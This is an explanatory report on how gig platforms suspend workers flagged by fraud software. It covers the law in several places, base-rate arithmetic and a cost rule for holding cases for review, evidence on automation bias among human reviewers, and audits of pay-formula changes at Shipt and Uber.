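Suppose a courier has worked on a delivery app for two years. On Monday 7 December 2026, the app's software flags the courier for suspected theft because several customers in one building have reported missing meals. Someone else is actually stealing the food from the lobby.

| Place | Can income stop before anyone has looked? | When must a person look? |
|---|---|---|
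| Seattle | Yes, if the company treats the case as egregious misconduct | During the investigation, which must end by 21 December |
| Australia | Yes, at least for a short suspension | When the courier answers the preliminary notice |
| United Kingdom | Yes | After the courier asks, normally within a month |
| Karnataka | No, the account stays open until at least 21 December | Before the notice runs out, to hear the courier's answer |

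In Seattle, the outcome depends on how the company classifies the accusation. If it treats the missing meals as theft, which would be intentional economic harm, it can block the account on Monday, and the courier may lose two weeks' income. If it treats them as a breach of its ordinary delivery rules, it has to investigate first and then give 14 days' notice, while the courier goes on earning.

Australian law does not treat a suspension of up to seven business days as unfair if the platform reasonably believes, for example, that someone has used the account for fraud. A suspension of that length would keep the courier off the app until the middle of the following week. The company could more easily show a reasonable belief if a person had read the complaints and noticed that they all came from one address. Uber suspended one driver for longer, from 11 November 2025 until it closed the account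 three weeks later. Fair Work Mate says the driver won the case.

The British courier has to ask for human intervention and may never get a review otherwise. If the courier asks on the Monday, the company normally has until 7 January to respond, because the GDPR's one-month deadline still applies.

Notice would help this courier more than a human decision-maker would. An employee in the EU who saw only the customers' reports could approve the block in a minute without learning about the lobby, because the directive doesn't require anyone to ask the courier first. With two weeks' notice, the courier could explain the thefts and suggest checking the building's cameras while still earning. But this helps only if someone at the company reads the explanation, and a fine of 5,000 rupees gives a platform little reason to make sure someone does. Australia's tribunal gives a stronger reason, because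 a company that ignores a good explanation may have to reopen the account and pay for the lost work.

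## Which flagged accounts should be suspended at once, and which held for review?

A platform should suspend a flagged account at once only if the flag is very likely to be right or if waiting would be dangerous. Fraud flags often meet neither condition. When few workers cheat, even accurate software can flag more honest workers than dishonest ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical platform has 100,000 workers, of whom 500 commit fraud. Its software flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of everyone else. Staff review each flag before anything happens to the account. Of the flagged workers, they clear 80% of the innocent ones and 10% of the guilty ones.

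| | Guilty | Innocent | Share guilty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All workers | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the software | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Suspended after review | 405 | 199 | 67% |

The software wrongly flags only one innocent worker in 100, but because just one worker in 200 is a fraudster, it flags more innocent workers than fraudsters. Review clears most of the innocent workers but still leaves 199 wrongly suspended. At 15 minutes a case, the 1,445 reviews take about 361 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

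The share of flags that are right is called precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If *r* is the share of workers who break the rule, *t* the share of them the software catches, and *f* the share of innocent workers it flags, then:

precision = *rt* ÷ [*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

The same software would be right in 83% of its flags if 5% of workers committed fraud, but in only 8% if 0.1% did. A supplier's figures from one platform may therefore be of little use on another. Ignoring *r* is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work on it by Bar-Hillel from 1980.

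Lowering *f* helps a lot. If the software flagged 0.1% of innocent workers and still caught 90% of fraudsters, 82% of its flags would be right. But a stricter test usually misses more fraud. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people once enough of their attributes match a profile. Requiring more matches makes false positives fall very quickly, but past a certain point the system also misses the people it is meant to find.

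A very low *f* is also hard to verify. According to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), setting a threshold at one false positive per 100,000 innocent cases requires about 1.5 million innocent cases, and even then the rate could be off by half. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 0.1% requires about 15,000 confirmed innocent cases.

Platforms can also underestimate their precision. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a system that flagged 466 users, only 81 (17%) of whom were recorded as confirmed fraudsters. Analysts then checked 20 of the others, found signs of payment fraud in every case, and estimated the true precision at 87% or more. However, the company had already deactivated all 20, and the analysts relied on its case notes, so they might have missed an account it had closed by mistake.

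### A rule for three choices

The platform can suspend the account, hold the case for review, or let it pass. The cheapest choice depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that this worker committed the violation.
- *W* is the harm from suspending an innocent worker, including lost earnings and what follows from them.
- *D* is the harm a guilty worker does while the account stays open during the review.
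- *c* is the cost of the review.
- *V* is the harm a guilty worker does if nobody acts on the flag.

Suppose *W* is €400, *D* is €150, *V* is €1,000 and *c* is €8 (15 minutes at €32 an hour). These values are invented. The last column gives the result for an average flag in the example, where *p* is 0.31.

| Choice | Expected cost | Average flag |
|---|---|---:|
| Suspend at once | (1 − *p*)*W* | €275 |
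| Hold for review | *pD* + *c* | €55 |
| Let the case pass | *pV* | €311 |

Holding a case costs less than letting it pass when *pD* + *c* < *pV*, that is, when *p* > *c* ÷ (*V* − *D*). Holding costs less than suspending when *pD* + *c* < (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* < (*W* − *c*) ÷ (*W* + *D*). With these values, the platform should hold every case with *p* between about 0.01 and 0.71.

A platform that could not hold cases for review would compare only €275 with €311 and suspend all 1,445 workers, 995 of them innocent.

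The idea comes from Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to classify a case. Engineers call this the reject option, meaning that the classifier rejects the decision, not the person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for a loss of 1 from a mistake and *c* from a rejection: the classifier should decline when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*. The rule for platforms gives the same result if *W* and *V* are both 1 and *D* is zero, since holding then has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between *c* and 1 − *c*. Unlike Chow's rule, it counts the harm done during the wait and weights the two kinds of mistake separately.

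This calculation gives a euro lost by a courier the same weight as a euro lost by a company, although €400 matters far more to someone with rent due. A platform that doubled *W* for this reason would hold cases for review up to a threshold of 0.83.

### If reviewers make mistakes or fall behind

The formula for holding assumes that reviewers always reach the right answer. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which applies a similar cost comparison to legal cases, warns that passing a case to a human "is not a guaranteed improvement".

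The reviewers in the example wrongly uphold 20% of flags on innocent workers and wrongly clear 10% of guilty workers. Including those mistakes raises the cost of holding an average flag from €55 to €136. Holding is still the cheapest choice for that flag, but the range of guilt probabilities for which it is cheapest shrinks to between 0.10 and 0.56. Less accurate reviews are less worth waiting for, so the rule depends on how often real reviewers catch mistakes.

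Delay matters too, because *D* grows with the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to an expert. Each question sent makes later ones wait longer, so the best threshold changes with the backlog. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises moderation systems with two fixed thresholds because they don't adjust for how many posts arrive or how many reviewers are working.

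If a backlog raised *D* from €150 to €600, the upper threshold, below which holding is cheaper than suspending at once, would fall from 0.71 to 0.39. A platform that lowered its threshold to match would suspend some couriers in a busy week whom it would have held for review in a quiet week on the same evidence. This difference in treatment is hard to defend to the couriers, and the platform can usually avoid it. Paying reviewers double to clear the backlog would raise *c* to €16 but lower the threshold only to 0.70.

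### If the probabilities are wrong

The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 turn out to be violations. Many scores are not calibrated. If developers train the software on equal numbers of fraudsters and honest workers and don't correct for this, it will give the flags in the example a probability of about 0.99, although only 31% are right. The platform would then suspend all the flagged accounts immediately, at a cost of €398,000. Holding them for review would have cost about €79,000 with perfect reviewers and €197,000 with the fallible ones.

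A platform with calibrated scores can recalculate its thresholds when the costs or the share of violators change, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains for medical tests, but it first has to notice the change. Knowles and Green found that alleged false information or documents accounted for just under 20% of Chicago's rideshare deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% in early 2026. More drivers may be submitting false documents, or the platforms may be wrongly flagging more genuine ones, and the city's data do not separate the two.

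Scores from language models need particular care. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a consistent bias in a model's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. They tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some comments. These models are older than the best now available, and none of the tasks involved suspending workers, so a platform would have to test its own system.

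*Beveridge* (2026) reports that general language models gave the same top confidence score to between 23% and 67% of their answers. No threshold can separate cases with identical scores, so the platform must suspend all of those accounts or hold them all for review. Models built to give calibrated probabilities did better, and the best one could decide 76% of cases on its own with 95% accuracy on those cases.

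A score can also be unreliable because the case is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish these novel cases from ambiguous ones, where the available data fit both answers. Two drivers with the same number of cancellation fees, one honest and one dishonest, are an ambiguous case, and a *p* near the middle describes it well. A new format of driving licence is a novel case. The software may give it an extreme score for no good reason, so a platform should test for novelty separately and hold novel cases whatever their score.

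A platform that suspends everyone above 0.71 without review gets little evidence about whether those workers were guilty. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes automating an action only where recent checks on randomly chosen cases support it, and leaving everything else to staff. In simulations on three sets of financial data, this automated 67% to 84% of decisions. Staff still had to look at 24% to 46% of cases, because they also had to do the random checks. Deng also proves that past checks cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast fraud changes.

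### Why safety allegations are different

When a passenger reports a drunk driver, *D* and *V* could include deaths. If *D* is €10,000, *V* is €20,000, and *W* and *c* are unchanged, holding is cheapest only up to a probability of guilt of about 0.04. Above that, the platform should suspend at once. Of the drivers suspended at exactly that threshold, 24 in 25 would be innocent.

That result is uncomfortable but correct if the costs are right, so it is very important to keep the suspension short. 10News' *Lyft driver says false DUI claim cost him hundreds* describes a driver whom a passenger accused of being drunk. The driver says Lyft took two weeks to investigate before reopening his account, and that he lost at least $600 in earnings. Most of the danger from a drunk driver passes within a day, so a one-night suspension would have prevented much of the possible harm at a fraction of that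 loss. A habitual drinker is still dangerous the next evening, which is a reason to investigate quickly.

Evidence can also shorten the wait. In *Becoming the fairest platform for flexible work*, Khosrowshahi (2023) announced that Uber would pay for a drug test for US drivers at risk of permanent deactivation over drug-impaired driving. His example is a passenger who smells marijuana left by the previous rider.

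Some laws require platforms to suspend a driver regardless of how likely the report is to be true. California's *Business and Professions Code section 7460* requires a prompt suspension when anyone reports a reasonable suspicion that the driver is impaired. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9554. Zero-tolerance policy; drug and alcohol use by driver; passenger complaints* requires an immediate suspension that lasts for the whole investigation. A platform in Arizona therefore cannot hold the case for review first, even if it has good reason to think the passenger is lying to get a refund.

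Regulators have some reason not to leave the choice to platforms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber could face $1.1-million state fine for failing to investigate drivers* (2017), California's regulator accused Uber of failing to act properly on 151 complaints about intoxicated drivers in one year. A company that doesn't pay for a crash may set *D* too low, just as it may set *W* too low when the worker bears the loss.

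Law can also rule out an immediate suspension. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide even when *p* is 0.99, so the account must stay open at least until someone on duty has reviewed it. If an account has been stolen, leaving it open for the two weeks' notice that Karnataka requires could do far more harm than the rule would allow.

### Who pays for a wrongful suspension

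The rule minimises the total harm, but a platform may count only the harm to itself. If it loses nothing when it suspends an innocent worker, its *W* is zero and suspending at once costs it nothing at any *p*, while holding costs at least €8. If it loses €50 in commission, it will suspend at once whenever *p* is above 0.21. It would therefore suspend the average worker in the example at once, although that worker is more likely innocent than guilty.

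Published systems can have the same gap. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a rule for sending content moderation cases to human reviewers. They based the cost of a mistake on the business a company would lose when undetected errors drove customers away. That cost does not separately include the harm to people whose posts the company wrongly removes. Including it would raise the cost of a mistake and send more cases to reviewers.

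Passenger lawsuits add to the pressure to suspend because they make the company pay for part of *V*. Moon (2026) reports one response in *Uber expands US driver background checks after sexual assault lawsuits*.

Australia has moved some of *W* back to the platform. In the Hotak case, Uber argued that the Fair Work Commission could not order lost pay because Uber had already reopened the driver's account. The commission disagreed. TWU's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025), a statement from the union that ran the case, quotes the commission's concern that Uber could otherwise reactivate workers during proceedings and "deny meaningful redress".

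Uber has since complained to a transport safety regulator that such laws endanger passengers (So, 2026, *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*). The objection has some force against orders to reopen an account. For example, the courier who won reinstatement in the Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) faced allegations of sexual misconduct. The objection is much weaker against orders for lost pay, which compensate the worker without reopening the account.

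### What a platform can do during a hold

A platform can often reduce *D* without closing the account. A measure that does an amount *m* of harm to an innocent worker and prevents an amount *s* of harm by a guilty one is worth taking when *ps* is greater than (1 − *p*)*m*.

If software flags an account because a thief may have changed its bank details, the platform can delay the next payment while the worker keeps taking jobs. Suppose the delay costs an innocent worker €10 and cuts *D* from €150 to €50. The delay is then worthwhile if *p* is above 0.09, and holding the account for review with the delay in place costs less than suspending it for *p* up to 0.87. The delay should cover only the suspicious payment.

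Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) says a problem with an alcohol delivery may lead the company to block only alcohol deliveries, so the courier can still carry food or passengers. This works when the risk is confined to one kind of job. It would do little about an alleged assault, since a dangerous courier could still meet customers on other jobs. In the EU, a human must decide on this kind of limit too, because it restricts the account.

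The platform can re-verify a flagged account by asking for more evidence before deciding. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that can pay for a customer's recent transactions or a report on device activity before it judges a suspicious payment. On a delivery app, the evidence might be a selfie or a new photograph of a document.

Suppose 95% of innocent workers pass such a test and 20% of guilty ones do. Of the 1,445 flagged workers in the example, 410 would fail, and 88% of those would be guilty, enough to justify suspending all 410 at once. The other 1,035 would stay on hold with a *p* of about 0.09. About 50 of the suspended workers would be innocent, so staff should review the suspensions first. The platform should allow enough time for a reply, or it will fail couriers who are busy driving.

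When the platform has to suspend an account at once, as after a report of drunk driving, it can pay the driver their average earnings until the review ends. This removes most of *W* and gives the platform a reason to finish the review quickly. Some of the money will go to guilty drivers, but a short review keeps that amount small.

Uber eventually estimated the amount for the Chicago driver with the temporary licence, so it can be done. By then she had been unable to make her car payments since January. Weekly payments during the review might have prevented this.

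## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some mistakes, but less reliably than lawmakers assume when they require human oversight. In many experiments, people checking software's recommendations accepted some wrong ones and overturned some correct ones. They seem to do better when the task is part of their job or when they have information the software lacks. There appear to be no published figures on how many mistaken suspensions any platform's reviewers catch.

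### Experiments on human review

A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The 1,411 participants were human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

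About a third of the participants chose without software. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Despite a warning that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate, participants followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Participants without software favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither gender, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men.

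Participants often rejected the software's advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The discriminatory model still changed who got the job or loan, so a reviewer who often disagrees with the software isn't necessarily correcting its errors. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

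Ben Green had reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which compared 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. Much of that research concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many face-recognition matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. But Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

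Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A platform that tests its reviewers only in the first month could get a misleading result.

More recent experiments suggest that the design of the task affects how many errors reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when correcting them took extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A platform may create the same problem if its staff can confirm a suspension with one click but have to write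 a justification for overturning it.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested users reporting illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Some had help from "evaluative" AI, which typically presents evidence for and against each answer instead of recommending one. These users were less likely to follow wrong advice but took longer when the AI was right. When the AI applied the rules too broadly, participants removed too much content, whether or not their AI was evaluative. That is worrying for workers, because a mistaken suspension is the same kind of error. However, the participants were not professional moderators.

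The choice of participants may explain some of the poor results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had little stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also used experts on suitable tasks.

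Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists of every experience level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Account reviewers have jobs to keep, but those who work to a quota may behave more like hurried crowdworkers than radiologists.

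### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A reviewer who sees a high fraud score first may read everything after it as evidence of fraud. A gap in a driver's GPS trace could mean a tunnel or a faked location, and the score makes faking seem more likely. Psychologists call this anchoring. Explaining the score doesn't always help. EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations led to worse choices of antidepressant treatment.

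Time quotas leave reviewers little chance to look for evidence against the system's decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without properly reviewing them.

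A reviewer who sees only the data behind a flag can check whether the software applied its rule correctly, but even a careful reviewer often can't tell whether the data are right or complete. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch data protection authority, gives the example of software that marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the employee had been at the dentist. A reviewer who knows about the appointment can quickly dismiss the flag, but one who sees only the clock-in times would probably uphold it.

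Some employers discourage staff from overruling the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. The Dutch authority reports that a trainer told staff not to correct the results because the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely overruled the algorithm, and the EDPS reports that some local managers forbade them to.

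Pressure from an employer can be less direct. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A platform reviewer may therefore uphold a doubtful flag without being told to, if they believe the company is more concerned about a lawsuit from a passenger than about losing one driver.

Accurate software creates a different problem, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare. If 2% of flags are wrong and a reviewer handles 40 cases a day, they will see fewer than one mistake a day on average. After many correct flags in a row, reviewers may be tempted to approve the next one without reading it. This applies less to fraud systems that flag more honest workers than dishonest ones, because their reviewers should see mistakes every day.

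### Working conditions inside platforms

Most of what is known about these conditions concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. The Dutch authority cites research on a large social network whose moderators were badly paid and typically had "only a few seconds to decide about each piece of content". The researcher concluded that the moderators mainly gave the impression of human control when there was very little. EDPS adds that technology companies often use subcontractors for this work, whose staff look at violence and child abuse material, often without mental health support.

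Account reviewers handle other kinds of evidence and may have more time, so these findings may not apply to them. Court records have not shown whether they do. The Amsterdam appeal court ruled on whether Uber had proved that its review was more than symbolic, not on how accurate its reviewers were. No public audit seems to show how long account reviewers spend on a case, what they see, or how often they clear the worker.

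### The Dutch guidance on meaningful human intervention

The Dutch authority's consultation text of March 2025 is unusually specific about how to organise a review. It covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's responsibility, and gives employers questions to work through instead of a checklist.

Reviewers should be competent to make the decision themselves and understand broadly how the algorithm reaches its results. They should consider all relevant facts, including those the algorithm cannot use, and be able to contact the person affected. For example, when a delivery service receives a complaint about a courier, software uses the customer's rating to judge whether the complaint needs investigating. A staff member separately judges whether it is specific and serious, because a vague complaint may be an attempt to harass the courier.

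The screen should give reviewers enough information without overwhelming them. A risk score of 0.5 means little unless the reviewer knows what it is based on and how it compares with other scores. The authority also warns against showing a score in red, because the colour can imply guilt, and suggests letting reviewers correct wrong data.

The organisation has to give reviewers enough time, but the authority sets no minimum because cases differ. Reviewers need real power to overrule the algorithm. Employers should check the quality of reviews but not punish reviewers for making a mistake. The organisation remains responsible for the whole process. Otherwise it could install a bad algorithm and blame the employee who failed to correct it.

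The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises it under the same four themes, with requirements for training, manageable workloads and monitoring. The guidance does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when one affects someone "substantially", according to the authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

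Two weeks later, the authority applied the guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax administration, which had reported human involvement in more than three quarters of its 100-plus tools for selecting tax returns and other cases. In the letter's annexes, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the authority told the tax administration to establish whether that involvement was meaningful. It added that time pressure or an unclear system could turn a reviewed decision into a solely automated one. On that reasoning, a platform could breach Article 22 of the GDPR by giving its reviewers too many cases.

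Courts may take a different view. Several respondents to the consultation asked what legal status the document would have, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Others argued that meaningful intervention is impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports. This objection is serious for a fraud score built from hundreds of signals, but matters less where a reviewer can check the underlying fact directly. For example, a reviewer can compare a courier's selfie with the profile photo without knowing how the face-recognition software works.

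### Ways to improve a review

One remedy for anchoring is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Some radiology departments encourage doctors to read a scan before seeing the AI's answer, and EDPS says this can reduce automation bias. On a platform, reviewers still get a hint when the score is hidden, because they know that software put the case in the fraud queue. The Dutch authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the queue is suspect.

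Hearing from the worker before deciding can supply missing evidence, which hiding the score cannot do. When Shipt accused Sandra C. of repeated late deliveries, for example, her screenshots contradicted its count. No experiment seems to have measured how much workers' replies improve the accuracy of account reviews, but there is strong reason to expect an improvement when the worker has facts that the platform lacks. Waiting for a reply delays the decision, and the Dutch authority warns that the request itself can be a burden. A platform should therefore ask about the specific fact in doubt instead of demanding a general defence.

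A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly upholds 20% of flags on innocent workers, their errors are independent, and a suspension requires both to agree, they will wrongly suspend 4% of those workers. But if each also wrongly clears 10% of guilty workers, the pair will clear 19%. The benefit for innocent workers shrinks if both reviewers see the same misleading score or if the second knows what the first decided. EDPS therefore distinguishes sequential review from parallel review, in which neither person knows the other's answer.

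Test cases with known answers can keep reviewers alert and measure their accuracy. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they found them. The Dutch authority proposes a similar test it calls "mystery shopping", in which the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice.

A platform could build its tests from old cases in which it later established the truth, for example because the issuing authority confirmed a licence. The tests should include real violations too, or reviewers could score well by clearing everyone. If reviewers correctly clear 80 of 100 wrongly flagged test cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Cases with a provable answer are probably easier than a dispute about what someone said in a car, so the result may overstate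 the reviewers' accuracy.

Reviewers may improve little with practice if they get no feedback. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they were given an explanation of the algorithm. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. According to the EDPS, training that exposes reviewers to the software's failures does seem to reduce automation bias.

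### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect, and the final Dutch guidance lists it as one of the measures to monitor. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how many wrong recommendations they caught.

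The invented teams below each review 1,000 flags. Two pairs have identical override rates but very different results.

| Team | Wrong flags | Wrong flags overturned | Correct flags overturned | Override rate | Innocent workers suspended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful, with accurate software | 20 | 18 | 10 | 2.8% | 2 |
| Careless, with poor software | 400 | 20 | 8 | 2.8% | 380 |
| Careful, with poor software | 400 | 360 | 30 | 39% | 40 |
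| Guessing, with accurate software | 20 | 8 | 382 | 39% | 12 |

Reviewers can miss hundreds of wrongful suspensions when their overturn rate is low, or release hundreds of guilty workers when it is high. The Dutch authority's consultation text therefore treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation. Sudden changes and large differences between reviewers who handle similar cases are worth investigating. Setting a target would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning flags at random. The authority also warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm, so a platform should judge reviewers on test cases and not on how often they agree with the software.

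### Does prior review only add cost and delay?

Green's evidence supports a strong argument against prior review. If people are bad at judging algorithms, review costs money and keeps dangerous workers on the platform longer without making decisions more accurate. Green adds that review can give organisations a false sense of security, so that they adopt a flawed algorithm because they expect staff to correct it.

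Whether this argument holds depends partly on how often the software is wrong. Mediocre reviewers might overturn half of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones. The invented costs from the earlier suspension example include €400 for each innocent worker suspended. With those costs, if 690 of 1,000 flags are wrong, the reviewers are well worth having, because they prevent €138,000 of harm at a cost of about €68,000 in staff time, missed violations and harm done during the wait. If only 20 are wrong, they do more harm than good, because they prevent €4,000 of harm at a cost of about €197,000. A platform can't know which case it is in unless people check at least a sample of the flags.

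The experiments may also underestimate what a good review can do. The Joint Research Centre's study deliberately limited the software to information that participants could also see, so participants, unlike a reviewer who has read a driver's reply, had no extra facts with which to correct it. Green's own counterexample from Allegheny County shows that staff can catch errors in practice.

The argument also doesn't favour replacing prior review with appeals. The person who hears an appeal can defer to the score just as easily, and by then the worker has already lost income. If reviewers at a particular platform add nothing, moving them to the appeals stage won't help. The platform needs to improve the review or stop using that flag to suspend people.

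## How can a change to workers' pay be checked before it applies?

A platform can test a new pay formula on jobs its workers have already done to see who would gain and who would lose before anyone's pay changes. Human review, the usual check on a suspension, is less useful for checking a change to pay. A reviewer can judge one disputed deduction, but a cut of 50 cents a job across thousands of workers looks unremarkable in any single case.

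### Four ways software changes pay

A new pay formula changes how the platform calculates all workers' earnings. An individual pay offer sets the rate for one worker on one job. A deduction takes money out of a worker's earnings, and a clawback takes back money the platform has already paid. The platform may also withhold a payout, for example during a fraud investigation.

| Action | Whom it affects | How fast | Can the platform repay the loss? |
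|---|---|---|---|
| New pay formula | Everyone paid under it | From the next job, then for months or years | Yes, once someone works out what the old formula would have paid |
| Individual pay offer | One worker, on one job | Within seconds | Rarely, because a worker who refused a low offer has no finished job to correct |
| Deduction or clawback | One worker, after the job | By the next payout | Yes, if the worker notices it |
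| Withheld payout | One worker, sometimes for a week's earnings or more | At once | Yes, but not always the late fees and debts that follow |

Human Rights Watch examined seven platforms in the United States and found that six used opaque pay formulas that changed frequently. The seventh, Amazon Flex, paid a flat hourly rate.

### Shipt's secret formula

Shipt used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of what the customer spent. During 2020 it moved them in stages to an algorithm that it said based pay on effort. According to a letter from Human Rights Watch (2020), the company showed workers an estimated pay range for each order and guaranteed the lower end, but did not explain how the algorithm worked.

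Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, audited a change to Shipt's pay formula with workers who texted screenshots of their pay to a chatbot. The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Because the old formula was public, the researchers could calculate what it would have paid for the 3,119 orders paid under the new one. On average, workers gained 57 cents an order. But 41% of them earned less than before, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose every week, so their losses did not even out.

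Comparing the two formulas on the same orders rules out smaller orders as the reason workers earned less. The sample is weaker, because organisers recruited the workers and people with pay cuts had more reason to join. The chatbot also misread some screenshots. The researchers removed inconsistent records, but a few errors may still have looked like pay changes.

Shipt told Gizmodo that some orders would pay more and others less, while average base pay stayed consistent (*Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*). The audit doesn't contradict this. Shipt also had a reasonable case for changing its old formula, which paid $20 for a $200 order of a few expensive items but only $9.50 for a $60 order of heavy ones. Any formula that paid more for the heavy order without raising total pay would leave some workers worse off.

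### Dynamic pay at Uber in the UK

British Uber drivers used to receive a fixed share of a fare based on time and distance. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pay, under which it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The data came from Uber's records, which the drivers had requested under data protection law. For 114 drivers, the researchers could compare the year before the change with the year after. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The average for all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, counting waiting time as working time and before costs such as fuel.

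The study cannot show how much dynamic pay contributed to this fall, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed too. The drivers had also signed up with the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most others. OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025), an incident database entry that also covers a second study, says the algorithm directly reduced drivers' earnings, but the British data do not establish that.

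Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said drivers see what a trip pays before accepting it, and that its average weekly share of fares had been stable for several years. Binns and colleagues partly support the last point. They found that Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25%, but its median share had risen to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half.

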